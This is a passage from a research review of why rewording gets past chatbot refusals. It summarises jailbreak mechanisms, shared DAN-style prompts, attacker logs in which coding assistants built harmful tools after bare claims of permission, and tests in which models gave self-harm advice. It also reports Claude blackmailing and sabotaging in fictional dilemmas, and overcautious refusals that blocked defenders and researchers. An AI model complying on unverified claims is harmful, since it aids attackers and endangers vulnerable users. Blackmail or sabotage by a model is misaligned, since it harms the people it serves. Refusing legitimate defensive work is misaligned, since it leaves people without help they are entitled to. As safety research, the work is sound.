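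Ease and discoverability also mean something different when the user is in distress. For a cyberattack, they indicate how soon a determined person could use the technique. A distressed user may not be looking for a technique, and may get a harmful answer just by rephrasing a question. Such a failure deserves a high rating because it can happen by accident, even if nobody would post it on a forum.

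The hazard list that Maple and colleagues use is a better starting point. It includes suicide and self-harm, privacy, and specialised advice such as medical or financial guidance, and they recognise that whether an answer is appropriate can depend on how vulnerable the user is. But their benchmark grades one answer at a time. Liao and colleagues came closer to measuring this kind of harm in their study of simulated users in crisis, because they counted how often a product behaved harmfully over 20 turns. A severity scale for user harm would need to account for both who is likely to be in the conversation and how long the harmful behaviour continued.

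## Why a change of wording can change the answer

A chat model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another, even when any human reader would see that both ask for the same thing. Some researchers attribute this to what training rewards and what it leaves out. Others look for the cause in the model's internal activity.

### What training rewards and what it misses

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations. The first, competing objectives, is that a chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. If refusing would mean breaking a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlikely, the model may answer instead.

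Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers far less. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in a rare language or format without having learned to refuse it.

Competing objectives better explains persona modulation, because staying in character is an instruction, while mismatched generalisation better explains simple rewrites. Nested prompts probably involve both, because completing a scene or a table is an instruction and safety training may contain few harmful requests laid out that way. Iterative refinement needs no separate explanation, because it searches until it finds whatever weakness the model has.

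If objectives compete, removing the conflicting instruction should bring refusals back. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests. An attack that asked GPT-4 to open its answer eagerly worked on 22% of them, but on only 6% when it asked for a plain greeting instead. The difference is about five requests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A second attack set rules that made refusing awkward. It worked on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules.

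Mismatched generalisation can also make a more capable model easier to attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read requests written in a certain computer encoding and gave harmful answers to 3% of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%. By contrast, the best role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of requests to GPT-4.

The same explanation implies that training against one kind of attack will protect mainly against that kind. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The role-play prompt that worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 never worked on Claude, which even refused a harmless request made in the same way. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method got Claude to comply. These models are no longer in use, but Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Llama 2 to refuse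 one kind of nested task and it still answered another.

Both explanations are loose enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Wei and colleagues also had no access to the closed models' training, so they could confirm the explanations only indirectly.

### The first words of an answer

Refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. On one set of harmful requests, Llama 2's chat model opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that refusal training largely teaches models these openings.

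Researchers compared two chat models with the base models they were built from. At each point in a harmful answer, they measured how much the chat model's next-token predictions differed from its base model's. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The base models had no safety training, but they also gave far fewer harmful answers when their answers began with a refusal. Depending on the refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as low as 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to as low as 1.0% for Gemma.

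A little probability shows why training might stop there. If $x$ is a request and $h$ a harmful answer whose first token is $h_1$, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(\text{rest of } h \mid x, h_1)$$

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance that the model starts to comply multiplied by the chance that it continues once it has started. Training can reduce this product to zero by changing only the first factor and leaving the second at 1. The model will then look perfectly safe in ordinary tests, but if an answer happens to start differently, nothing discourages the model from finishing it. Normal training rarely corrects this, because people don't write example answers that give half the instructions and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal also never gets to the later part of a harmful answer, so training doesn't penalize what it would have written there.

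This would explain why trying again helps, since each attempt is another chance for the reply to open differently. It may also explain part of the effect of personas and nested tasks, because a character's speech or a chapter wouldn't naturally begin with a stock apology. It doesn't explain why putting a question in the past tense gets an answer, since such a question calls for no special opening.

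Qi and colleagues then trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary conversations. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time before this training and 2.8% afterwards, with only a slight loss of quality on ordinary requests. The gain was smaller against gibberish strings, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same set of requests. They did not test personas, nested prompts or rewrites, so their results don't show how much this training would help against readable jailbreaks.

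Safety training can reach beyond the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but that they are easy to detect only by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn and reading the activity there. Even models that rarely refuse partway through an answer therefore seem to have the information needed to do so.

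### A direction for refusal

At each step, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged these states over harmful requests and, separately, over harmless ones. The direction from one average to the other controlled refusal in all 13 open chat models they studied.

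Suppressing this one component made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

On this account, a wording succeeds if it keeps the refusal signal weak when the answer begins, even if the model still correctly identifies the subject. Arditi and colleagues found that gibberish strings weaken this signal.

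Later studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions from 11 sets of requests, including unsafe ones, incomplete ones and ones beyond a model's abilities, and found that the directions clearly differed. When they removed the safety direction, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unsuitable for reasons other than safety.

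Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, for example from citing a policy to asking for missing details. So a developer who simply strengthens any of these directions will also block more legitimate requests.

### The assistant axis

Refusing is only one habit of the character a chat model normally presents. A base model can continue text in the voice of almost anyone, and later training teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how firmly three open models stay in that role (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B).

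The researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the model the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They discarded the answers in which the model did not play the role and averaged its internal activity over the rest. Each role's average was a point in the model's internal space. They computed a point for the model answering as itself in the same way.

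They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models the main direction ran from fanciful characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's default character lay almost at the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the assistant axis as

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

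where $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activity when the model answers as itself and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles it fully adopted. A model's position on the axis is a measure of how assistant-like its current activity is.

The axis seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers steered two base models along it, the models wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. Assistant training apparently builds on helpful human characters that the model already learned in pretraining.

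A test of how this relates to jailbreaks used 1,100 prompts from the persona set that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. The models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Pushing the models' activity towards the assistant end greatly reduced the harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, because the models usually gave a harmless answer on the same subject. For example, one model had suggested vandalism before the change and recommended boycotts and complaints to regulators after it.

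In another test, a model took on a role, answered an unrelated question, and then received a harmful one. The further the role had moved it from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Leaving the assistant role removes a protection, but much of the remaining variation depended on the role itself. Although an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, the demon gave more harmful answers.

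Ordinary requests can move a model back toward the assistant end. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a criminal persona and tracked its position through a conversation. Questions about the character's background moved it further from the assistant end, while requests for explanations and practical advice brought it back. Qwen had answered the earlier harmful requests in every repeated run, but after enough of these ordinary requests it refused the next harmful one in half of the runs. This was a single conversation, but a larger analysis of simulated conversations is consistent with it. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well but predicted the change from its previous position poorly. The effect of ordinary requests may also help explain why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' long conversations faded.

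A model can move away from the assistant end even when no one is attempting a jailbreak. Simulated conversations about coding and writing kept all three models near that end, but emotional disclosures and philosophical talk about AI moved them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily and by the end was encouraging the user's thoughts of suicide.

The researchers then tried limiting the movement, a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is the model's internal activity at some layer and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed on the axis, the method replaces $h$ with

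$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the current position on the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1. When the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. When it is below $\tau$, the formula raises it to $\tau$ without changing any activity unrelated to the axis. They set $\tau$ near the assistant's typical position and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

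Capping cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not suffer, and a few rose slightly. With the cap on, Llama's reply identified the distressed user's messages as a sign of serious trouble. The results are impressive for a method that requires no retraining, but a 60% cut would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of the persona prompts working. The researchers also reported results on the same tests they used to choose the best setting, which probably makes the figures slightly too favourable.

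None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and none reasoned before it answered. But there is a hint of the same effect in a commercial model. In tests of whether Claude Sonnet 4 would sabotage research in a fictional scenario, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that it misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, report that a prompt matching a bad character can bring that character out. But they had first trained small models to have the bad character, so their result is weaker evidence about products whose developers trained them to have a good character.

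### Testing the explanations against each other

If a jailbreak works through competing objectives, the model should detect the harm in the prompt but still fail to refuse. If it works through mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training has not generalised to that kind of prompt, the model should not detect the harm at all.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by measuring the harmfulness and refusal signals separately in successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the pattern for Llama, and Qwen's was similar.

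| Prompt | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Strong | Strong | Both strong |
| Well-known persona prompt | Strong | Weak | Both strong |
| PAIR's rewritten requests | Weak | Strong | Both strong |
| Request disguised as computer code | Weak | Weak | Both moderate |

The competing-objectives explanation predicts the persona result. The code result fits mismatched generalisation, since the model could carry out the request but its internal activity looked much as it does for a harmless one. Both explanations therefore seem right, for different prompts. The last column also supports Qi and colleagues, because the refusal signal did return in the first two kinds of jailbreak, but only after the answer was under way, and the model carried on.

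The refusal signal stayed strong while the model read PAIR's prompts, but the model answered anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction decides whether a model refuses, and with Chua and colleagues' own summary, in which successful attacks suppress that direction. PAIR can produce many kinds of prompt, including personas, so averaging over them may obscure several mechanisms.

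If a jailbreak can activate one of the two signals without the other, training that ties them together should help. Chua and colleagues trained the models so that harmful requests activated both signals, during the request and during the answer. Average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen, without an overall rise in refusals of harmless requests. On Llama, the success rate fell from 24.5% to 1.0% for DeepInception's nested scenes and from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR. It fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% for requests disguised as code, as one would expect if there was hardly any harm signal to tie to a refusal. The final tests left out attackers who know about the defence, and also the persona prompt, even though the method has the clearest rationale there.

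Results for the code disguise also support the 2023 prediction about capability. Before the extra training, the disguise worked on 35.0% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 68.8% of those to the 70-billion-parameter version, which was presumably better at reading the disguised requests.

The assistant axis explains much less about rewrites than about personas. Requests for explanations and practical advice keep a model at the assistant end of the axis, and a question about how people once did something is a request of this kind. Capping would therefore probably do little against past-tense questions, though Lu and colleagues did not test this.

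### Teaching rules and reasons

A change of wording should have less effect on a model that works out the purpose of a request and checks it against a rule. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment to try to train models to do this. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers remove the rules from these examples, filter out poor examples, and train a model on the rest so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. They often follow this with reinforcement learning.

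OpenAI's early reasoning models did poorly against past-tense questions but comparatively well in LJ-Bench. Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning about rules, because these models differ from their predecessors in many other ways.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using several reasoning models as teachers. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, more than half the answers were safe for many of the prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single try. The small models could evidently reason their way to a refusal, but whether they did depended partly on chance, even when the wording stayed the same.

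Unsafe answers also tended to come with internal activity closer to that of the original model, before it had learned to reason about safety. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose, from eight answers, the one whose activity was least like the original model's. Average attack success fell by 28% to 35% on three sets of tests, and the improvement remained after reinforcement learning. Accuracy also fell, by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, though the paper describes the loss as minimal. The original model's unsafe tendencies had persisted after it learned to reason about safety, at least in small models trained to copy another model's reasoning. A large model trained on its own reasoning might do better.

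Anthropic has stronger evidence for teaching models the reasons for good behavior, although it concerns a different kind of failure. Kutasov and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

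The researchers got equally good results by training a model on conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, using about a twenty-eighth as much text as their largest set of direct examples. This model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The advice conversations looked very unlike the test, so the model had probably learned something more general than a response to one kind of scene. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

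That sort of generalisation would make a model less sensitive to wording, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They even think it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, because that is a narrow problem. Researchers could test the idea directly by teaching one copy of a model the rules by example, teaching another copy the reasons as well, and giving both the same requests in many wordings. Some dependence on wording would probably remain, since even Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about its values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

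## How people get past refusals in everyday use

Researchers or their programs wrote most of the prompts in the studies described so far. Evidence about everyday users is patchier, because companies hold the conversations and publish little about them, but it suggests that these users rely on much cruder methods than those in research papers. They copy a prompt from a website, tell the model they have permission, or keep rephrasing the request.

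### Prompts that strangers share

In early 2023 the best-known jailbreak was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a persona prompt that users posted online for others to copy and alter. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts of all kinds that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. The researchers classed 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks, mostly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way.

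Most people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each, and the most active one refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. A few persistent hobbyists could therefore supply jailbreaks to many people who didn't know how to write their own.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of near-identical prompts. More than 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts each, and these lasted an average of 42 days. The 11 larger groups lasted an average of 208 days and spread across seven sources. The original DAN group appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October. People probably copied and varied the prompts that worked and dropped the rest. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts in public, where companies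 might notice them, and one group of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

To measure how well the prompts worked, the researchers took five from each of the 11 larger groups and combined each with 390 questions that broke OpenAI's rules at the time. They asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests, and ran this set on several models. They also tried the prompts on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. The figures are shares of answers.

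| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The 41% in the first column is less alarming than it looks, because OpenAI's rules also covered subjects such as political lobbying and legal opinions, which the model discussed freely. The March version answered 96.7% of the plain questions about lobbying but only 89.6% of those with a jailbreak, because some of the jailbreak prompts were clumsy enough to cause a refusal. The questions about illegal activity are a better test, and on those the average jailbreak raised the answer rate from 5.3% to 51.7%.

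The sharp fall in November is the most interesting result. OpenAI had evidently made the model refuse the jailbreak prompts themselves rather than the subjects they asked about. The new version answered plain questions as often as before, but it refused to do a simple sum when the researchers attached old jailbreaks to it. Llama 3 later reacted to popular jailbreaks in much the same way in Chu and colleagues' tests.

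A copied prompt therefore eventually stopped working, and could then do worse than using none. This kind of fix works well against people who copy prompts without understanding them, who seem to have been the majority. It was much less effective against people willing to edit the prompts. Small changes in wording raised the best prompt's success rate on the November version from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

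OpenAI has long since replaced all these models. The collection shows what people posted, but not how many others tried it or what they wanted. The Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 13,500 members, many of whom may only have been curious, while the largest general ChatGPT forum had 2.3 million.

### What attackers typed

The best recent evidence on people with criminal aims comes from *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. AI coding tools log the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Hackers had accidentally exposed such logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and Talos gathered them from users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

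Talos found that users usually claimed to have permission for the work, or to own the equipment, and the model went ahead without any evidence. Some users also spread a job over several sessions so that no single session revealed the job's purpose. Talos came across no sophisticated encoding or trickery.

A plain claim of permission doesn't fit neatly into any of the four families of attack. The user only adds a statement about themselves, which an honest security tester would add too. They don't give the model a different character, reword the request, or place it inside a scene.

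One user with little knowledge of programming wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and described the project as a test of a home network. After a few questions, the model built the tool. Later in the conversation, there were signs that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and the model objected repeatedly. These objections were sound, but they came after it had delivered the basic software. Such a delay is a serious weakness when the user can keep the harmful product.

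In a second, worse case, a user planned to email tens of millions of addresses. The model correctly objected that the people on the lists had never signed up and that the message would mislead them. The user replied that the recipients were former members of the user's own website, and the model dropped its objection entirely. The names of the data files pointed to other companies, which was good evidence against the user's claim, but the model made up an innocent explanation for them.

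Refusals did little to prevent misuse in the cases that Talos describes. One user who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Skill mattered more, since novices produced tools that worked poorly and that they could not improve, while experienced attackers built very capable ones. Both groups got past refusals easily, so the ease of a jailbreak was a poor predictor of the damage that followed.

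The logs come from people careless enough to expose them, so they probably leave out the most careful attackers, who may use better techniques. They probably also make refusals look less useful than they are, because a person who gave up after the first refusal would have left little worth finding. These opposing biases make the logs weak evidence of how often a bare claim of permission was enough, though they are strong evidence that it could be.

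### Five turns of conversation

The attackers in the logs seldom got everything from one message, and most ordinary users don't either. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers approached the subject gradually and, within five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information that the safeguards should have withheld.

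This July 2026 test showed that a few turns of conversation could defeat the safeguards of all three products, but it didn't show how often this would happen. The 88% success rate in the article's headline seems to come from a separate study that Cisco published in May.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, and concluded that none eliminated the risk from an attacker who keeps adapting. The highest attack success rate over several turns was 88.3%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but that was for one model in one setting. The same model's rate was 43.5% in a different setting, so it is a mistake to quote 88% as the result for chatbots in general. The difference between the two settings is arguably the more useful finding, because a company that builds on a model may choose a setting for cost or speed without knowing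 that it affects safety. Cisco asked developers to publish such effects.

The study also found that a model's success rate against single prompts did not reliably predict its behaviour over a conversation, DIGIT reported. The gap between the two was smaller for developers whose public statements stressed safety, according to CFO Dive. However, five companies are too few to establish much of a correlation, and a small gap can mean that both rates are low or that both are high.

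Cisco's testers had a specific goal and adjusted each message to reach it. Most users don't do this, so the study's success rates probably overstate how often ordinary conversations get past refusals. Still, a user who explains more after a refusal, or returns to the subject later, may unintentionally do much the same thing as a tester.

### Tests that simulated young and distressed users

The people with most to lose from a failed safeguard may be those who never set out to attack anything. (In the United States, anyone having thoughts of suicide can call or text 988, a crisis line, at any time.)

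In the summer of 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds to open three ChatGPT accounts. The group's report, *Fake friend* (2025), notes that ChatGPT did not verify their ages. Each account had its own theme (self-harm, eating disorders or substance abuse) and 20 prompts prepared in advance, according to *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025).

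The Center then repeated its questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 answers as dangerous. The Associated Press reviewed over three hours of the conversations for *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning followed by detailed, personal and harmful advice. A test that only checked for warnings would have passed many of those answers. OpenAI responded that it was still refining how ChatGPT handles sensitive situations, and it introduced parental controls that September.

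The result is good evidence that the safeguards for teenagers were poor at the time. But "more than half" refers to answers to prompts that the Center chose because they were risky, and the Center also graded the answers. It probably used the same 60 prompts throughout, in which case the 1,200 answers include 20 for each prompt. Repeating the prompts would make the rate for those 60 more precise, but would add no information about what other teenagers ask.

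Another 2025 test examined the effect of giving a reason. Annika Schoene, a researcher at Northeastern University, asked four leading models for advice that could help someone harm themselves. All four refused at first but complied when Schoene described the question as hypothetical or as research, according to Mello-Klein, in *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions*. The models had detected the danger in the plain request but then accepted a reason that anyone could give and nobody had checked, much as the coding tools did in the Talos logs.

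Schoene and her colleague Cansu Canca have since tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health subjects, over hundreds of conversations. Northeastern Global News' *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* reports that most of the models now resisted repeated attempts to get past their refusals on suicide and self-harm, an improvement on the two subjects of the earlier criticism.

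The chatbots did much worse on subjects such as eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions. All the chatbots were more likely to fail when the researchers hid the simulated user's intent. Some were stricter about insomnia or gambling than about eating disorders, which are far more dangerous.

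This resembles what happened to DAN. Companies fixed the failure that had drawn attention, but the fix did not extend to similar failures. Schoene asks why they haven't given the other conditions the same protection. The question is fair, because the improvement on self-harm shows that they can do much better when they try.

The ranking of products is less certain. In the Northeastern test, Claude was the safest overall and Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model, but in Liao and colleagues' simulated crisis conversations, Grok did far worse than Claude. The Northeastern researchers were trying to extract information, while Liao and colleagues were observing how a product treated someone in distress. A chatbot could be strict about giving out information and still respond badly to a person in distress.

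None of these tests measures how often real users get harmful answers. OpenAI has estimated that around one million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If safeguards failed one in a thousand of them, that would be about 1,000 people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. The two figures come from different months, but they suggest that roughly one user in 900 sends such messages. The estimate covers only explicit signs, so it probably misses many people who presented their distress as a story or a school project.

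### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his suicide, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), which gives the plaintiffs' side.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In a court filing, the company argues that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argues that Raine broke its terms of service, which require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid use for self-harm. OpenAI says Raine got around the warnings, partly by presenting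 requests as fiction, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*.

The family sees the same weakness as a fault in the product. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*, their lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the session nor started any emergency procedure that a user couldn't bypass with something as simple as fictional role-play. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response disturbing and accused the company of blaming Raine for using the chatbot as OpenAI had designed it to be used.

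So the two sides largely agree that a fictional purpose could get past the safeguards, and disagree about whose fault that was. The terms of service may matter in court, but OpenAI's argument is a weak defence of the safeguard, because a protection for teenagers has to withstand the excuses a teenager is likely to think of.

According to OpenAI's own filing, Raine also told ChatGPT about years of recurring suicidal thoughts. If those messages came before the fictional explanation, they were strong grounds for doubting it. ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help suggest that it had detected the risk at some level. None of this settles whether ChatGPT caused the death, since a safeguard can fail without causing what follows.

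Safeguards can also fail when the user gives no false purpose. When the family sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said, without addressing the specific allegations, that the protections "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). If the length of a conversation alone can weaken the safeguards, it may be impossible to tell from one harmful answer whether the length or the user's explanation was responsible.

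Outsiders have had trouble judging the dispute because they have mostly seen what each side chose to quote. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 the family chose to keep only some of them sealed.

The Raine case is still unresolved. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). Raine is among them (Superior Court of California, *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Focal News counted 33 coordinated lawsuits by December 1 (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI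 Over Deaths* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

The lawsuits can establish what happened in particular conversations, but not how common such conversations are, because people sue over the worst outcomes.

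### When the stated purpose is true

A user who gives a purpose for a request, such as writing a story, may be lying to get a prohibited answer, may be telling the truth, or may be in distress and find it easier to ask on behalf of a character. A user can be both truthful and in distress, since people in distress do write fiction, sometimes about themselves.

Rejecting every user's claim of a legitimate purpose harms the users whose claims are true. In July 2026, while the AI company Hugging Face was dealing with a breach of its systems, the model it mainly relied on refused to analyse the forensic data. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* cites the incident as an example of a "safety penalty" on defenders. Constantin reports that Claude blocked US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention researchers during an outbreak. Meanwhile, attackers in the Talos logs got help by claiming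 to do legitimate work.

A little probability shows why the claim itself is worth so little. The odds that a user is honest, after the user has made a claim, are

$$\text{odds before the claim} \times \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{honest})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{dishonest})}$$

If dishonest users make the claim as often as honest ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Dishonest users may even make it more often, since honest users don't always think to explain. A model that becomes more helpful after the claim is therefore responding to almost no information. Evidence that's harder to fake can change the odds, such as a vetted account or, in the email case, file names that contradicted the story.

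The right response also depends on whether honest and dishonest users need the same thing. In security testing they often do, because testers and criminals want the same working code. The provider then has to decide whom to trust, and any mistake will either help an attacker or hinder a legitimate tester.

Conversations about self-harm are different because a novelist can write a truthful scene about despair without practical details of how someone might act on it. The model can help with the scene, leave those details out, and ask how the writer is doing. An honest novelist loses very little, and a distressed person gets something better than either the details or a refusal. Some users, such as clinicians, will need specific information, but a general chatbot can reasonably send them elsewhere.

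A flat refusal is much easier to build, and a cautious company might be tempted to apply it to every mention of suicide. Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who co-wrote another 2025 study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, warned against this in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*: "And that's not what we want." A person who has finally managed to raise the subject may stop talking about it after a refusal, or may try a chatbot with weaker safeguards, as the attacker in the Talos logs did.

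## Whether model training alone can protect users

A developer could respond to all these failures by training its model to refuse more reliably and leaving the rest of the product unchanged. The argument that this would not be enough has four premises:

1. Whether a model refuses depends partly on how the user words the request.
2. People with no special skill can find another wording in a few attempts.
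3. A model receives only text, so it cannot verify who is asking, how old they are or what they have authority to do.
4. The company running the product has information that the model lacks, such as the account's history and its repeated attempts.

If all this is true, protecting users has to depend partly on controls outside the model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link. The email can be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, because the malicious part is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model would have to stop writing emails to be sure of never writing a phishing email. They hardly rely on jailbreaks, which they consider potentially fixable. Their argument depends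 more on what a model can know about its users, so it would hold even if developers made refusals completely insensitive to wording.

### Whether newer training makes wording irrelevant

The reason a user gives can change a model's answer even when the rest of the request stays the same. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, reports a pilot study in which 27 models received requests for help with terrorism, each in a single message with no jailbreak technique. The models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research. Two of the models had no safety training left and complied almost every time. They probably raised the 17% figure by about six points and the 42% figure by about four, so they don't explain the gap.

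OpenAI has conceded that its older refusal training was brittle in this way, and it now trains models differently. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two requests for the same technical information about fireworks. OpenAI's o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The new method, safe-completion training, grades the answer instead of the intent behind the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns a reward of

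$$r = h \times s$$

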